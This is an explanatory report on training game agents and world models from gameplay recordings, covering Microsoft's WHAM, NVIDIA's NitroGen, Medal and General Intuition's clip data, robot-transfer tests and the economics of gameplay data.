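To test consistency, Kanervisto and colleagues took 1,024 ten-second recordings that the model had not trained on. They gave it the first second of each, plus all the player's controller inputs, and had it generate the rest of the video. They then compared the generated and real videos using Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much two collections of videos differ in appearance and movement. The distance generally fell as the models got larger and trained for longer. The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, could generate coherent sequences of up to two minutes.

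To measure diversity, the researchers compared the model's controller inputs with those of real players using the Wasserstein distance, the least average change needed to turn one set of inputs into the other. Random inputs scored 5.3, while the trained models came close to the distance between two samples of human inputs. The largest model did slightly worse than one with 894 million parameters. The researchers suspected that its larger number of image tokens had made training focus less on the controls. The score improved when they gave errors in the controls ten times as much weight.

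This measure compares the overall mix of inputs, not the situations in which they occur, so a model that jumped as often as people do, but always at the wrong moment, could still score well. The generated videos give some evidence that the variety was sensible. From one starting point, for example, the character sometimes circled the area and sometimes went straight for a jumppad, which launches players across the map.

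To test persistence, the researchers pasted an object or character into a scene, gave the model one or more of the edited frames, and checked whether the addition was still recognisable during the next second. A character also passed if it left the view in a plausible way.

| What the researchers added | Persisted after one edited frame | Persisted after five edited frames |
|---|---|---|
| Power cell | 58% | 86% |
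| Another character | 45% | 85% |
| Vertical jumppad | 58% | 98% |

Seven of the researchers judged the videos without knowing how many edited frames the model had received. Giving it ten edited frames instead of five brought no significant improvement. The test was fairly easy, since the player's character stood still and all the additions already existed somewhere in Bleeding Edge. The results therefore don't show that a designer could add something entirely new to the game.

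### Choosing among the players' habits

WHAM can imitate the players' whole range of behaviour, but a designer may want a computer-controlled character that behaves in one particular way. Jelley and colleagues studied this problem with a separate agent they trained on 9,875 hours of play on the Skygarden map.

Each team on this map starts on a small island, and players take one of three jumppads to the main island. Their choice can depend on where their opponents are. The researchers first trained the agent by behaviour cloning and ran it 1,000 times. It reached a jumppad in 56 per cent of runs and used all three in roughly the proportions people did, favouring the middle one. An agent that pressed buttons at random never reached one.

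The researchers then trained the clone further on 300 successful human runs, 100 for each jumppad. It reached a jumppad 89 per cent of the time and divided its runs more evenly among the three. An agent trained only on those 300 runs failed about twice as often. If it missed a jumppad, it kept running into the wall behind the pad, because none of its examples showed how to recover. The clone, which had first learned from the larger dataset, could sometimes turn round and try again. Broad recordings of ordinary play can contain recoveries that a small set of clean demonstrations lacks, and learning from them reduces the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described.

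Jelley and colleagues then set out to make the agent always use the left jumppad. They recorded more of its runs and compared them in pairs, preferring runs that reached the left jumppad, then runs that reached another one, then runs that reached none. Between otherwise equal runs, they preferred the faster one. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the agent to earn that reward. About 100 comparisons were enough for the reward model to pick the preferred run more than 90 per cent of the time. After roughly a day's worth of play, the agent consistently went to the left jumppad.

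The researchers compared these runs using a fixed rule instead of human judges, so the comparisons contained none of the mistakes or disagreements that people would introduce. They estimate that a person could have made 100 comparisons in under an hour, but they did not test this.

Training the agent to go right was much harder. After the same amount of practice, it reached the right jumppad only about 40 per cent of the time. The 300 demonstrations were balanced between the jumppads, but the agent trained on them hardly ever went right from the two starting points on the right-hand side. Only 1 per cent of its successful runs to the right jumppad began there.

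Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the agent sometimes tries it. Jelley and colleagues updated their agent after every 16 runs. If an agent takes a route in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that a batch of 16 includes the route at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent, so most updates would give the agent no example of it to learn from.

The original clone, whose behaviour was more varied, learned to go left and right about equally well, though it succeeded less often overall. The researchers got better results by having the agent imitate the 20 per cent of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest before starting reinforcement learning. They could then train it to use either jumppad nearly every time.

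AlphaStar and VPT's Minecraft agent needed a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep them close to human play. Jelley and colleagues found the penalty unnecessary, probably because they changed only the last part of the network. Their task was also far simpler. It lasted about ten seconds, and the agent had to keep just one of three behaviours it had already learned.

### From seven years of play to 28 hours

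Katja Hofmann, who led the WHAM project, told VentureBeat that the same design would work for any game with a suitable dataset. Six weeks after WHAM's release in February 2025, Microsoft published a version for the 1997 shooter Quake II. According to Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments*, this version trained on one week of play by professional game testers, whom the team told to concentrate on one level.

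This version produced more than ten frames a second, fast enough for people to play inside it. It had a memory of only 0.9 seconds, so a player could make an enemy disappear by looking at the floor and back up. Xbox had suggested that Muse could help bring older games to new devices, but the Quake II team said it wasn't trying to reproduce the full game.

In 2026 Stevenson and colleagues at Microsoft used the Bleeding Edge recordings again to build WHAM-RT, which drafts a whole frame at once and then refines it, instead of predicting picture tokens one at a time. It runs at 17 frames a second, 79 times as fast as WHAM. Six experts compared short clips from the two models. They preferred WHAM in 44 per cent of comparisons and WHAM-RT in 20 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest.

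The team also tried using much less data. Players spend much of their time near the starting points and in the corridors that lead away from them, so a random sample contains many similar scenes and misses remote parts of the map. The researchers divided the map into a grid, chose 1,000 places that players had reached, and took the next 100 seconds of play from each. This gave them 28 hours of recordings, all with the same character. They compared the results using Fréchet Video Distance, where lower is better:

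| Model and training data | First 16 frames | 900 frames |
|---|---|---|
| WHAM | 48.6 | 243.7 |
| WHAM-RT, one year of play | 57.4 | 488.5 |
| WHAM-RT, 28 selected hours | 61.9 | 298.5 |
| WHAM-RT, 28 random hours | 65.9 | 297.7 |

Over 900 frames, or 90 seconds, the models trained on the two small datasets scored better than the model trained on the full year of data. The tests used only the character in the selected recordings, while the full-year model was trained on all thirteen characters, which may explain part of the gap. Careful selection made almost no difference to this score at 900 frames, but on another measure the carefully selected data produced videos that covered more of the variety in real play.

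The method also needed more play than the 28 hours suggest. WHAM-RT reused an image encoder trained on the larger Bleeding Edge dataset, and the researchers had a full year of recordings to select rare locations from. A small studio with a new game would have neither, although it could ask testers to visit every part of the map, as Microsoft did for Quake II.

Microsoft's gaming division has also turned to AI that writes software. In October 2026 its head, Asha Sharma, announced a small group called Xbox Labs. The memo, quoted in *Asha Sharma Announces Xbox Labs To Turn 'Emerging Ideas' Into New Experiences* (Gilbert, 2026), discusses coding agents, old games rebuilt for new hardware, and games remixed into one another. *Xbox leans into AI with Xbox Labs* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company wants to work on such projects with players as well as its own developers.

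According to Sharma's memo, people spend more than 72 billion hours a year playing Xbox games. That is over a million times the playing time in the Bleeding Edge dataset, but it counts hours played whether or not Microsoft records them or uses them to train AI.

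## NitroGen: gameplay videos that show the controller

Microsoft had the controller inputs for Bleeding Edge because the game's servers saved them. People who post gameplay videos rarely share their inputs, but some display them on screen. They use software called an input overlay, which adds a small picture of a gamepad to the video and highlights each button as the player presses it. At first, mainly speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, used overlays, but players of many action games, including casual players, have since adopted them.

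*NitroGen*, a January 2026 paper from the chip company NVIDIA and four American universities, describes how researchers turned these displays into action labels. They searched for public videos with overlays and picked a range of games and skill levels so that no single game would dominate. They collected 38,739 videos from 818 creators, or about 71,000 hours. After filtering, they trained an agent, also called NitroGen, on 40,000 hours covering more than 1,000 games.

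### From a picture of a gamepad to an action label

The software first had to find the controller on screen, which varied in type, size and transparency between videos. The researchers used about 300 pictures of common controllers as templates. The software took 25 frames from each video and looked for distinctive points that also appeared in a template. It accepted a match if at least 20 points lined up after it moved, stretched or rotated the template. It then cropped the video to the region that matched best.

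A neural network read the cropped pictures two consecutive frames at a time. It classified each button as pressed or not and located each stick on an 11-by-11 grid. The software found each stick's resting position by averaging its location over the frames in which it was centred, then scaled its movements to between −1 and 1.

To train this network, the researchers needed images with known controller inputs. They made 8 million by adding controller displays with random button and stick positions to frames from the videos, so nobody had to label the frames by hand. They varied the size, transparency and video compression to imitate real uploads.

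Before training the agent, the researchers covered the gamepad overlay in every video. Otherwise the agent could have learned to read the highlighted buttons instead of looking at the game, a skill that would be useless in a game without the overlay.

The researchers also removed inactive stretches, because an agent trained on all 71,000 hours did nothing too often, as the early VPT clones had in Minecraft. They kept only the stretches in which the player was using a button or stick at least half the time, which left 55 per cent of the material. Unlike OpenAI's filter for VPT, this one keeps short pauses within active play. It probably still removes many longer pauses in which players were planning or hiding, so the agent has fewer examples of people waiting on purpose.

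### How accurate the labels are

To check the labels, the researchers recorded play from six games along with the true inputs, and varied the type, size and transparency of the overlay. Average accuracy was 0.96 for buttons. For the sticks they used R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σₜ (aₜ − âₜ)² / Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²

Here aₜ is the stick's true position at moment t, âₜ is the position the software read, and ā is the stick's average position. Perfect readings score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The sticks scored 0.84, which means that the typical error was √0.16, or 0.4 times the normal spread of the stick's positions. The labels therefore capture the general direction of a push better than its exact strength. *NitroGen* also gives the results for each type of controller:

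| Controller | Button accuracy | Stick R² |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Xbox One | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Xbox Series X | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| PlayStation 3 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| PlayStation 4 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| PlayStation 5 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The button score may hide mistakes on rarely used buttons. If a player presses a button in 4 per cent of frames, software that never detects the press is still right in the other 96 per cent. The researchers give no separate scores for each button. Pillai and colleagues cite a model for labelling recordings of computer use that had an F1 score of 0.78 overall but only 0.14 for its "press" action.

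Even correctly read inputs can mislead an agent. Overlays show presses slightly late, and players can change how sensitive the sticks are or reassign their buttons, so the same button may make one player jump and another attack in the same game. The frames also include things that aren't part of the game, such as livestream chats and requests to subscribe.

### Why the game picture is often not enough

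Most gameplay videos have no controller overlay. An inverse dynamics model, like the one OpenAI built for VPT, can infer the player's inputs, but many inputs barely change the picture. Pillai and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, give the example of a player steering a car into a wall, where the car stays in place and only the angle of its wheels changes slightly. Other inputs, such as adding an item to an inventory or using up a limited resource, have effects that show up much later.

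Movement in the picture can also have several causes. Pillai and colleagues gave their model an estimate of how far each point in the picture moved between frames. In the racing game Trackmania, this raised the average F1 score across five keys from 0.746 to 0.791. But the estimate does not show whether the player is walking forward or the camera is moving forward. In the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077, the model twice labelled walking backwards as walking forwards, once in a corridor with few visual details. Weapon movements and the impact of being shot probably also caused errors.

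They trained the same kind of model separately for each game. These are its F1 scores:

| Key | Trackmania | Cyberpunk 2077 |
|---|---|---|
| W (forward) | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| S (brake or backward) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| A (left) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| D (right) | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Space bar | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Overall accuracy in Cyberpunk 2077 was still 91 per cent, because players leave most keys unpressed most of the time. The model had only about an hour of training data for this game and processed clips of a quarter of a second. More data can't help it detect a key press that has no visible effect within the clip. Extending the clips to 0.8 seconds didn't improve the results, but Pillai and colleagues still expect that detecting some delayed effects will require longer clips or a model with memory.

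*D2E* is more optimistic about inferring inputs. It reports that one inverse dynamics model, trained on many games, can label games it has never seen. This would make far more video usable than overlays can, since only a fraction of players display their controllers. However, the model misread many key presses in two unfamiliar games, so its labels need checking for each new game.

An overlay shows a button press even when the press has no effect in the game. The software that reads the overlay doesn't depend on how each game works, so it can process all 1,000 titles. The results are still pseudo-labels, and Wang and colleagues group them with the output of inverse dynamics models.

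### How the agent chooses its actions

NitroGen has 500 million parameters. It takes a single frame as input and produces the next 16 actions, each covering 16 buttons and two sticks. The researchers tried giving it more than one past frame but found no benefit. They adapted the design from GR00T, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, and removed the part that handles language.

They trained it by behaviour cloning, using a method called flow matching. Let a be the actions a player took, ε random noise, and t a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

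x = (1 − t)ε + ta

The network receives x, t and the game frame, and learns to predict a − ε, the change that would turn the noise into the player's actions. When playing, the agent starts from fresh noise and turns it into an action in 16 steps.

The noise allows the agent to reproduce the different choices players make. Suppose seven players in ten push the stick fully left at a fork (−1) and three push it fully right (+1). A model trained to predict the average position would output 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, a partial push to the left that no player made. A well-trained flow-matching model ends up near −1 from about seven in ten random noise samples and near +1 from the rest.

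The researchers tested the agent on 30 tasks in ten commercial games. It attempted each task five times, and people judged whether it succeeded. The tasks included beating enemies, reaching places and using game-specific abilities. Without extra training on any one game, the agent completed between 38 and 62 per cent of tasks on average, depending on the kind of game and task. Some games had fixed levels that the agent could have seen in its training videos, while others generated new levels each time. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the two, so memorised levels probably don't explain most of the successes.

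Each game paused while the agent chose its next actions. The researchers checked that pausing didn't change how the games behaved, but they left real-time play for later work.

### What the 52 per cent gain means

NitroGen's best-known result is a gain of up to 52 per cent on unseen games. The researchers left one game out of the agent's initial training, then trained the agent further on recordings of that game. They compared it with an agent of the same design trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same computing power. They did this for a 3D action role-playing game and for a roguelike, a type of game whose levels change on each attempt.

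| Game and recordings used | Tasks | From scratch | With initial training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action role-playing, 30 hours | Combat | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
| Action role-playing, 30 hours | Navigation | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Action role-playing, 30 hours | Game-specific | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |
| Roguelike, 60 hours | All | 48.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Roguelike, 120 hours | All | 57.8% | 65.6% | 13% |
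| Roguelike, 240 hours | All | 76.0% | 81.0% | 7% |

The 52 per cent is the relative increase in combat, from 48.3 to 73.3 per cent, a difference of 25 percentage points. This was the best result, and the agent had already trained on 30 hours of the supposedly unseen game. Skills such as fighting and finding a path seem to carry over between games, while game-specific abilities mostly don't.

In the roguelike, doubling the recordings of the game helped more than the initial training did. An agent that learned from scratch on 120 hours completed 57.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 53.0 per cent for the agent with initial training and 60 hours. An agent that learned from scratch on 240 hours also did better than one with initial training and 120 hours. A developer who can easily record more play of a game may gain little from the internet videos.

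The researchers suspect that the action role-playing game benefited more because the dataset contains more games like it. Action role-playing games account for 34.9 per cent of the hours, followed by platform games at 18.4 per cent. Coverage of individual games is also uneven, with more than 1,000 hours each for 15 games and less than ten each for 685. Strategy games and others that people usually play with a keyboard are scarce.

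Other accounts of the gain leave out the further training that preceded it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that predict their environments, reports a "52% improvement on unseen games". The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to create universal AI agents for all worlds with NitroGen* presents the gain as the result of placing the agent in an unfamiliar game. When *NitroGen* appeared at a computer vision conference in June 2026, its summary specified that the gain comes after fine-tuning.

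### Results in other researchers' tests

NitroGen did much worse in tests that other researchers designed. Ouyang and colleagues gave it 300 Minecraft tasks, with eight attempts at each, and it completed none. The tasks came as written instructions, which NitroGen cannot follow. Its developers had chosen tasks for their own tests where the opening image gave enough information about what to do.

In the same study, NitroGen succeeded in 8.8 per cent of attempts at 170 tasks in browser games. That was low, but among the earlier specialised game agents, only a version of GameScaling did better. The general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B reached 10.4 per cent without the study's additional training on games.

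NitroGen also came last among the three specialised agents in Wang and colleagues' test on big-budget games, scoring slightly below guessing. Software had to translate its gamepad actions into keyboard and mouse inputs, and an empty answer counted as wrong. Each question also included an instruction that NitroGen couldn't use. The results show that it isn't a general game-playing assistant, but they are weaker evidence of how well it reacts in action games with a gamepad.

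### The creators and the release terms

The researchers call the videos "publicly available". Their paper doesn't mention asking the creators for permission, obtaining a licence for the videos or having an ethics review. It doesn't name the video sites, though The Decoder identifies them as YouTube and Twitch. The creators chose to show their inputs to viewers, but nothing in the paper indicates that they knew NVIDIA would train an agent on their videos. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025), owners of YouTube channels sued NVIDIA over the videos it used to train another model, Cosmos.

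NVIDIA and its partners have released the dataset, the test tasks and the trained agent. The *NitroGen* website doesn't give licence terms for the dataset or specify whether it includes the videos or only the labels extracted from them. In notes published with the code, MineDojo says the project is "strictly for research purposes" and is not an official NVIDIA product. That disclaimer doesn't settle what other developers may do with the creators' videos.

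## Medal and General Intuition: clips shared by players as training data

General Intuition, an AI company that announced its first big investment in October 2025, trains agents on game clips from its sister company, Medal. Medal's service records clips of people's games and can record their actions at the same time. This gives General Intuition a steadier supply of data than NitroGen's developers had, since they had to search public websites for videos that showed a controller. General Intuition wants its models to work in robots and vehicles too. *D2E*, the most detailed public test of whether game data helps robots, used recordings other than Medal's.

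### How Medal collects clips

Medal's software runs in the background while someone plays on a computer. It can detect an exciting moment, save it as a short clip, and help the player edit and share the clip, according to GamesBeat's *Medal appoints Ken Colton as CEO following General Intuition spin-off*. The service earns most of its money from advertisements.

More than 17 million people use Medal each month and are on track to upload three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). That is about 175 clips a year for each monthly user. If the average clip lasted 30 seconds, a year's uploads would total 25 million hours, about 350 times as much video as NitroGen's developers collected.

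Pim de Witte, who founded Medal and now runs General Intuition, claims that leading robotics and world models train on less than 1 per cent of the action data his company is "capable of training on" (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*). That is the amount of data the company could use, which may be far more than its models have trained on.

The two companies have the same parent company. Ken Colton, who took over from de Witte at Medal, told GamesBeat that General Intuition had given Medal the main objective of growing, because more players would mean more data.

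### Verbs or key presses

Medal's recorder can add a picture of the player's keyboard or controller to a clip and count the player's actions per minute. Medal says its software checks each input on the player's computer to see whether it is a game action, translates it into a verb such as "jump" or "rudder-left", and discards the original input. The software stops recording when the player switches to another window. It is also meant to ignore typed text and numbers, so it doesn't pick up passwords or chat messages.

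Medal describes the training data in the same way. It says the data includes actions such as "player moved forward" and events such as "goal was scored", and that the actions are "not raw key presses". De Witte calls the clips "action-labeled videos", which could mean that the labels record either in-game actions or button presses. Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, the notes to a podcast interview with de Witte, also refers to action labels and links to Medal's explanation of its privacy measures. *Unified Pretraining for Games and Robotics*, by the market research firm Sacra, contradicts Medal's account by describing the clips as recording which buttons players pressed.

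Sacra's description conflicts with Medal's, but the practical difference may be small. When a player turns on the keyboard overlay, the software draws the keys into the video, so anyone with the clip can see what the player pressed. NitroGen's software read most buttons correctly from similar displays, and Medal lists controller overlays among the data its models use. Medal could therefore keep its promise never to store or send raw key data while General Intuition still received the key presses in the video. Even without an overlay, an action such as "jump" usually reveals which button the player pressed in a game with standard controls.

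Verbs have an advantage for training because "jump" means the same thing whichever button a player has assigned to it. But they may lose detail, such as how far the player pushed a stick or how long they held a key. Medal's public explanations don't describe the format of the labels precisely enough to tell how much of this detail they keep.

It is also unclear how many clips have labels. The interview notes give the same figure, 3.8 billion, for "action-labeled" clips and for all of Medal's highlights. But players can switch off input recording, so either the figure is imprecise or General Intuition uses a model to infer some of the labels.

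General Intuition has also planned to collect exact inputs from paid players. Its draft *Nerve Privacy Policy* (May 2026) describes a platform, Nerve, that records which keys people press, when, and for how long. This suggests that the labels on Medal's clips lack some detail the company wants, although Nerve would also let it choose the games and tasks.

### The opt-out setting

Players can stop Medal from using their clips for AI by turning off a setting called AI Research and Development. Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training*, a help page updated in October 2026, says that while the setting is on, Medal may use a player's uploaded clips and the information attached to them. The choice covers the player's account on both the desktop app and the website. Medal has moved the switch from its privacy menu to a separate "Medal AI" page.

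The setting is almost certainly opt-out, meaning it is on unless a player changes it, though Medal doesn't state the default outright. On its help page, Medal explains how players who object can turn the setting off, and in its blog post about General Intuition it also describes the choice as turning off something already running.

In the blog post, Medal promises that opting out "will remove all of your past data". The promise isn't on the help page, and Medal doesn't say in the post whether General Intuition also deletes its copies. Deleting a clip would keep it out of future training, but a model already trained on it would stay the same unless the company retrained it.

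According to Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat*, Medal's privacy policy allows the company to share clips, their metadata and data derived from them for AI development and model training, and lets users opt out of sharing personal information with third parties. This opt-out could cover less than the AI setting, because a company might argue that a clip without a name attached isn't personal information.

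Nerve's draft policy contains no promise like Medal's about past data. General Intuition would own the recordings and keep them indefinitely, even after a player closed their account.

### Agents that learn from clips

General Intuition's agents take in video frames and produce actions in real time, and they first learn by imitating the players in the clips. According to Latent Space, the company trains large policies and then compresses them into models small enough to run at the speed of a game. The compressed agents can still navigate, hide and look round corners as people do. The interview notes describe the agents as playing like humans and sometimes better, but give no success rates.

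De Witte also says the method carries over from simple games to realistic ones and then to video of the real world. But predicting actions in a video is easier than controlling a robot. The video continues the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong, so small errors can't compound.

The company plans to move from imitation to reinforcement learning by making the clips playable. For example, a world model could take a clip of a driver crashing, start from the frames just before the crash, and generate what would have happened if the driver had braked sooner. An agent could then try many responses to the same danger. This would work only if the world model correctly predicted the results of actions the players didn't take.

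### MIRA and its bot players

*MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 technical report by General Intuition, the research laboratory Kyutai and Epic Games, is the fullest public account of a General Intuition model. It describes a world model of Rocket League, a game of football played with cars. Four people can drive at once in the match the model generates.

MIRA learned from 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches, 82,983 in all, in which a publicly available bot called Nexto drove all four cars. Kyutai states that *Rocket Science*, the public version of the dataset, contains no human player data. MIRA therefore shows that General Intuition can build a world model from exact inputs, but it does not show that Medal's clips are suitable for training one.

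The model compresses each player's video into a small grid of numbers, ten times a second. It then predicts the next grids from the earlier ones and from everyone's key presses:

p(zₜ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here zₜ stands for the compressed views of all four players at step t, and aₜ for the keys all four are pressing. Microsoft's WHAM used only one player's controls, so it had to treat the other players as part of the environment. Hu and colleagues found that models given all four players' views and controls predicted matches much better than single-player models. A Medal clip normally comes from one player's computer, so a world model trained on such clips would have to infer what the other players were pressing.

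Errors compound in world models, as they do in behaviour clones, because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. During training, Hu and colleagues added a different random amount of noise to each frame so that the model learned to continue from imperfect pictures. The finished five-billion-parameter model generates 20 frames a second on one graphics processor. Its picture quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period they measured, and some matches ran for hours without collapsing.

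The bot matches were easier for a model to learn from than people's clips would be. They took place in three arenas, every car followed the same policy, and the game is almost fully predictable given all four players' actions. Medal's clips come from many games and from people who play in different ways, and opponents are often hidden from view.

### Testing game data on robots

*D2E* tests more directly whether human play can help a robot. The researchers, mostly from the Korean company MAUM.AI, started with a general one-billion-parameter model for images and text. They trained one version on 259 hours of human play from 20 games. They trained a second version first on about four times as much pseudo-labelled YouTube play, and then on the human recordings.

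They then trained both versions on robot demonstrations. As a control, they gave the same robot training to the original model, which had no game training. These are the success rates:

| Test | No game training | Human play | Human play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated robot arm | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated robot arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
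| Real robot arm, putting a cube in a box | 70.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

More than four-fifths of the LIBERO gain from human play came from the long tasks. The control already succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time on the other three groups of tasks, which left little room for improvement.

The control may also have needed more training. The researchers followed an existing training recipe for LIBERO but ran it for only about 15,000 steps, a tenth of its usual length. On some tasks the control made little progress for the first 1,000 steps, while the version trained on human play improved at once. Game training may therefore have given the model an early advantage that longer robot training would have reduced. Each LIBERO result also comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

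On the real arm, the control succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts and each game-trained version in 24 of 30. This result is weak because chance could easily produce a difference of three. Every version had also learned from 208 demonstrations of this one task beforehand, so game data supplemented the robot data but didn't replace it.

The YouTube videos raised the navigation score by eight points, mostly in cases where the robot had misleading instructions, but lowered the LIBERO score by more than four points. The researchers suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, which pseudo-labels don't supply, while finding a route depends more on planning. They say the difference needs further study.

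Because the control had no extra training, the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the players' actions or simply from more training on video. A version trained on the same games with the actions shuffled would help separate these explanations.

None of the tests involved a car, although the game data included about 20 hours of people playing Euro Truck Simulator 2. De Witte's argument for vehicles rests on rare events. In the post that Takahashi quotes, he told investors and recruits that on any given day Medal's players have more accidents in simulated vehicles than happen in the whole United States. Crashes are scarce in recordings of real driving, so examples from games could be useful. But players can crash for fun and without getting hurt, and a simulated car may not handle like a real one, so the number of crashes doesn't show how many resemble real accidents.

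### What highlights leave out

*D2E*'s players recorded whole sessions, following prompts that covered activities such as exploring, fighting and managing resources. For Medal's clips, a person or software chose each moment once its outcome was known. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *General Intuition*, describes each clip as an "action-packed highlight". Selecting clips this way can change what an agent learns even if every label is correct.

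An agent that clones saved clips learns how often people took an action in the clips, which can differ from how often they took it in play. If o is what the player saw and a is what the player did, then

P(a | o, saved) = P(a | o) × P(saved | o, a) / P(saved | o)

Suppose 1,000 players reach a fork, and 700 go left and 300 go right. The path on the right runs along a cliff, where spectacular things happen. Players save a clip after 1 per cent of trips to the left and 7 per cent of trips to the right. That gives 7 clips of going left and 21 of going right, so an agent trained to imitate the clips goes right three times in four, although most players went left.

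If players saved both kinds of trip equally often, the clone would learn the true split. So an agent can learn correctly from clips that over-represent exciting situations, as long as the chance of saving a clip doesn't depend on what the player did next. Highlights usually don't meet this condition, because people save them for the goal, kill or crash that followed.

Choosing clips by outcome can help a developer train a strong agent. DeepMind ended AlphaStar's imitation training with winning games for a similar reason. But a highlight can show a bad decision that happened to work. If a long shot hits once in 20 attempts and players save only the hits, the shot will appear to always work, and an agent that copies the clips will take it too often.

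Some highlights show failures. Colton told GamesBeat that his favourite clip shows a colleague in the climbing game *Peak* falling and hitting every exploding plant on the way down. An agent shouldn't copy that player, so General Intuition needs some way to tell which clips are good examples. The interview with de Witte mentions using "negative events" in reinforcement learning, where a failure can teach the agent what to avoid.

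Short clips also leave out much of ordinary play, such as waiting, travelling and working out what to do. A clip of a successful ambush may begin after the player has spent two minutes getting into position, so the agent sees only the attack. Routine recoveries from small mistakes, which helped the agent in Bleeding Edge, are probably rare too, since few people would share them.

Medal wants to use its new models to find key moments, suggest where to trim clips and save highlights automatically in every game. It plans to train the automatic recorder on the moments people already save. If those automatic clips become training data, later agents will learn from clips chosen to match what earlier players thought was worth keeping.

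## What gameplay data costs, who is paid and what could replace it

The price of an hour of gameplay data varies widely by source. Medal gives players free software in return for their clips, while other players earn an hourly wage for making similar recordings. Some studios now sell access to their games as training material. AI developers usually pay nothing to people whose online videos they use.

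### The cost of an hour

OpenAI paid $20 an hour to the players who recorded Minecraft for VPT, and rates in 2026 are similar. OpenTrain AI's August listing, *PC Gameplay Data Collection and QA Specialist* (2026), offers $18 an hour for video with matching keyboard and mouse records, and asks for experience of competitive or professional play. Claru's *Game Data Collector* (2026) appears to offer $15 to $25, though the dash between the numbers is missing. Mercor's undated listing, *Gameplay Recorder*, offers $12 to $14 for playing games such as Minecraft. Players generally use their own computers, and Claru requires a fairly recent graphics card.

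Judging AI models can pay several times as much as playing. Mercor, which recruits workers for AI laboratories, has advertised $50 to $75 an hour for writing test questions and grading models' answers. Mercor's *Consumer & Lifestyle Expert* lists gaming among the fields, but the rates cover the whole consumer category. Recording ordinary movement pays less than judging or playing. OpenTrain AI has offered people in Latin America $6 an hour to film themselves with a head-mounted camera, and $10 to $15 for similar work in the United States.

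Online video is far cheaper. OpenAI trained its labelling model on 1,962 hours of paid play, which cost about $39,000, and used the model to label 70,000 hours of video. That comes to 56 cents per hour of labelled video, before the cost of computing. OpenAI also spent about $320 on crowdsourced work to help filter out unsuitable videos, half of which went to Amazon in fees. These sums include no payment to the people who made the videos.

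AI developers can pay licensing companies for game data instead of hiring players themselves. Worldmodeldata, a start-up in Cambridge, England, raised £7 million in July 2026. It licenses data from game developers and communities, according to Tech.eu's *Worldmodeldata lands £7M to turn gaming data into AI training* (2026). According to Dina's *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games* (2026), the company packages video with players' inputs and the game's 3D state, but it had not yet signed a contract with a customer.

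Worldmodeldata wants a library of one million hours. UKTN's *Worldmodeldata raises £7m to accelerate gaming data for AI training* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target date, while Tech.eu gives the end of 2027. The company can't rely on the £7 million it raised to pay players by the hour. That comes to £7 for each planned hour, which is less than any of the wages above for recording play, and the money must also cover staff and software.

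GamesBeat's *Origin Lab raises $8 million to glean AI training data* reports that Origin Lab, a competitor, already has a contract with a leading AI laboratory and exclusive agreements with more than 20 publishers, covering over 50 games. None of these reports gives a price per hour, so they don't show whether licensed data costs more or less than hiring players.

Medal doesn't pay for ordinary clips. At 30 seconds a clip, its players upload about 25 million hours a year. Recording that much play at $12 to $25 an hour would cost $300 million to $625 million a year. The comparison is rough, because a developer who pays players can choose the games and record whole sessions, and would probably need far fewer hours.

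### What investors are paying for

The sums offered for Medal and its sister company General Intuition have risen quickly:

| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's reported bid for Medal | $500 million | – |
| October 2025 | General Intuition's seed round | $134 million | – |
| January or June 2026 | Second round | $320 million | $2.3 billion |
| September 2026 | Third round | $220 million | $6.2 billion |

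OpenAI made an offer for Medal to get its data, but Pim de Witte turned it down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* (2026). Takahashi reports that General Intuition has since raised more than $650 million in total.

Sources disagree about when the second round closed. GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* says it closed in January 2026. On 18 June, SiliconANGLE relayed a TechCrunch report that the company was still in talks to raise about $300 million at just over $2 billion. Both name many of the same investors, so they probably describe the same round. January seems more likely because GamesBeat interviewed de Witte, and June may only be when the news came out. The valuation therefore rose 2.7-fold in about three months, or in eight if the June account is right.

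Medal takes in roughly 2 billion clips a year, according to SiliconANGLE, so OpenAI's bid was worth about 25 cents for each clip added in a year. At 30 seconds a clip, that is $30 per hour of footage, more than any of the wages for recording play. The comparison is rough, because the bid was for the whole company, including its software, its advertising income, the clips it already had and all those it would collect later. The clip count also dates from about a year and a half after the bid, and de Witte refused the offer.

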